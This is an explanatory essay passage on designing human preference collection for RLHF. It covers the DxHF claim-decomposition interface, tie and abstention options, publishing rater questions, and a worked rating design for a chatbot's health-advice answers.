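Raters may skim long answers, or forget the first by the time they finish the second. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses GPT-4 to break both answers into short claims. It shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and links similar claims across the two answers. Raters can still read the full texts.

In a test with 160 people, each person made five comparisons with the interface and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Accuracy was 66.3% with the interface and 61.6% with the ordinary display, and comparisons with the interface took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 people who were not always fully certain, the interface improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

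The alternative is to add raters. Three people who are each right 61.6% of the time would reach about 67% by majority vote if their errors were independent. The two extra raters would take at least 20 seconds, since the study excluded people who spent less than 10 seconds on a comparison. The interface therefore seems to take somewhat less of raters' time, and its advantage is larger if raters make the same mistakes, because voting can't remove those.

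"Accuracy" here means agreement with labels from an existing dataset, so judgments that repeat the earlier raters' biases would count as correct. The study used only ten comparisons and left out questions that needed specialist knowledge. It also excluded pairs that differed in length by more than 30 words, so it can't show whether a longer list of claims makes an answer look better. Shi and colleagues caution that the interface is unsuitable for judging tone or coherence, and that the language model behind it could introduce its own bias.

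### Ties and abstentions

Some common formats force raters to choose one answer over the other. Lambert notes that a comparison scale with an even number of steps rules out ties, while the public comparison site Arena lets users declare a tie.

Forcing raters to choose can change which answer wins if those without a preference choose by a surface feature such as length. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a preference, 36 for answer A and 24 for answer B. If 30 of the other 40 pick B because it is longer and 10 pick A, B wins 54 to 46, even though most raters with a preference favoured A.

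Allowing ties reduces the number of usable labels. Human raters in Bansal's study called 30.9% of pairs equal. The study's method for training on comparisons discards ties, so at that rate a developer would need about 45% more comparisons to get the same number of usable ones. A tie option also gives tired or careless raters an easy way to avoid making a judgment. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe "straightlining", in which people repeatedly pick the same option regardless of what they see.

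A tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the rater can't tell. The speech test separated the first two cases by offering "both good" and "both bad" as options. Adding "I can't judge this" would identify raters who lack the knowledge or have no opinion. This option suits ratings used as evidence about facts, because a guess is worse than no answer. It needs more care when the ratings have authority because they represent the public, since the remaining raters may no longer be representative if some groups abstain more often.

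### Publishing the questions

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a system will produce. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards. Its weak points include how developers define the population whose views they want, whether the questions measure the intended quality, and how the answers are combined. They conclude from OpenAI's public documents since 2017 that current disclosure doesn't let outsiders properly assess whose values a system reflects.

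Feedback collection needs to be far more transparent. Developers could start by publishing the questions, since small changes in wording can shift the answers. Readers would also need the answer options, the instructions, the rules for selecting and removing raters, and the method for combining answers. An outsider could then notice if a company that says it reflects public opinion had removed raters for disagreeing with its staff.

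Preference data is harder to release than labeling instructions, which OpenAI released for InstructGPT. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and standard contracts with data suppliers often forbid publication.

### A design for one health question

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I feel tired and have trouble concentrating." Buyl and colleagues use a similar message to show that the best answer depends on whether accuracy, referring people to experts or reducing anxiety comes first. Answer A urges the user to see a doctor soon. Answer B says that poor sleep is a likely cause, suggests a week of regular sleep and lists symptoms that would call for a doctor. If asked only "Which is better?", raters would each have to choose their own ranking of these aims, so the task splits the question, following Coyne.

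| Question | Who answers | Role | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more accurate, and how likely is a serious illness? | Clinicians | Evidence about facts | Cases with a known diagnosis |
| How many needless visits to a doctor are worth one serious illness caught? | A random sample of the public | Authority | Neutral facts about both outcomes |
| Which answer better fits the chatbot's intended tone? | Hired raters | Extension | Worked examples from the designers |

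The public's question is how to trade off needless visits against missed illnesses, so it suits a hidden series of choices like the one in Murcia. People would choose between policies described by their results for 1,000 users, and these choices would be mixed with choices on other subjects. If people are indifferent between 50 needless visits with 3 missed illnesses and 250 needless visits with 1 missed illness, they consider one missed illness as bad as 100 needless visits. The chatbot should then recommend a visit when the chance of serious illness is above about 1%.

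If clinicians put the chance at 1.2%, answer A gives the better advice. An ordinary matching task could reverse this ranking. If people filled in the number of visits and gave visits 50% too much weight, a missed illness would seem worth only 67 visits. The threshold would then rise to about 1.5%, and answer B would seem better.

The clinicians compare the two answers side by side, because Hsee's dictionary experiment suggests that people can overlook what an option lacks when they see it alone. The order is random, and some pairs appear twice to measure consistency. Clinicians can also answer "both accurate", "both inaccurate" or "I can't judge this", so they don't have to invent a preference.

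Half of the comparisons include a list of claims beside the full text. The DxHF study supports this for general questions but excluded questions that need professional knowledge, so the developer needs the half without lists to check whether the lists help clinicians. If a list again adds 18 seconds per comparison, using lists for 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three clinicians, would add 15 hours of work. The developer should judge the trial by cases where later tests established the diagnosis, not by how well the clinicians agree.

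The hired raters judge tone from the full text alone, because a list of claims doesn't preserve tone. They don't see the clinicians' verdicts, because knowing them could create a halo effect. After training, other clinicians score the chatbot's new answers one at a time, because Bansal's results suggest that testing a system in the format used to train it can make it look better than it is. The developer publishes all three questions with their answer options, and states that the public set the threshold for recommending a doctor and the company chose the tone.
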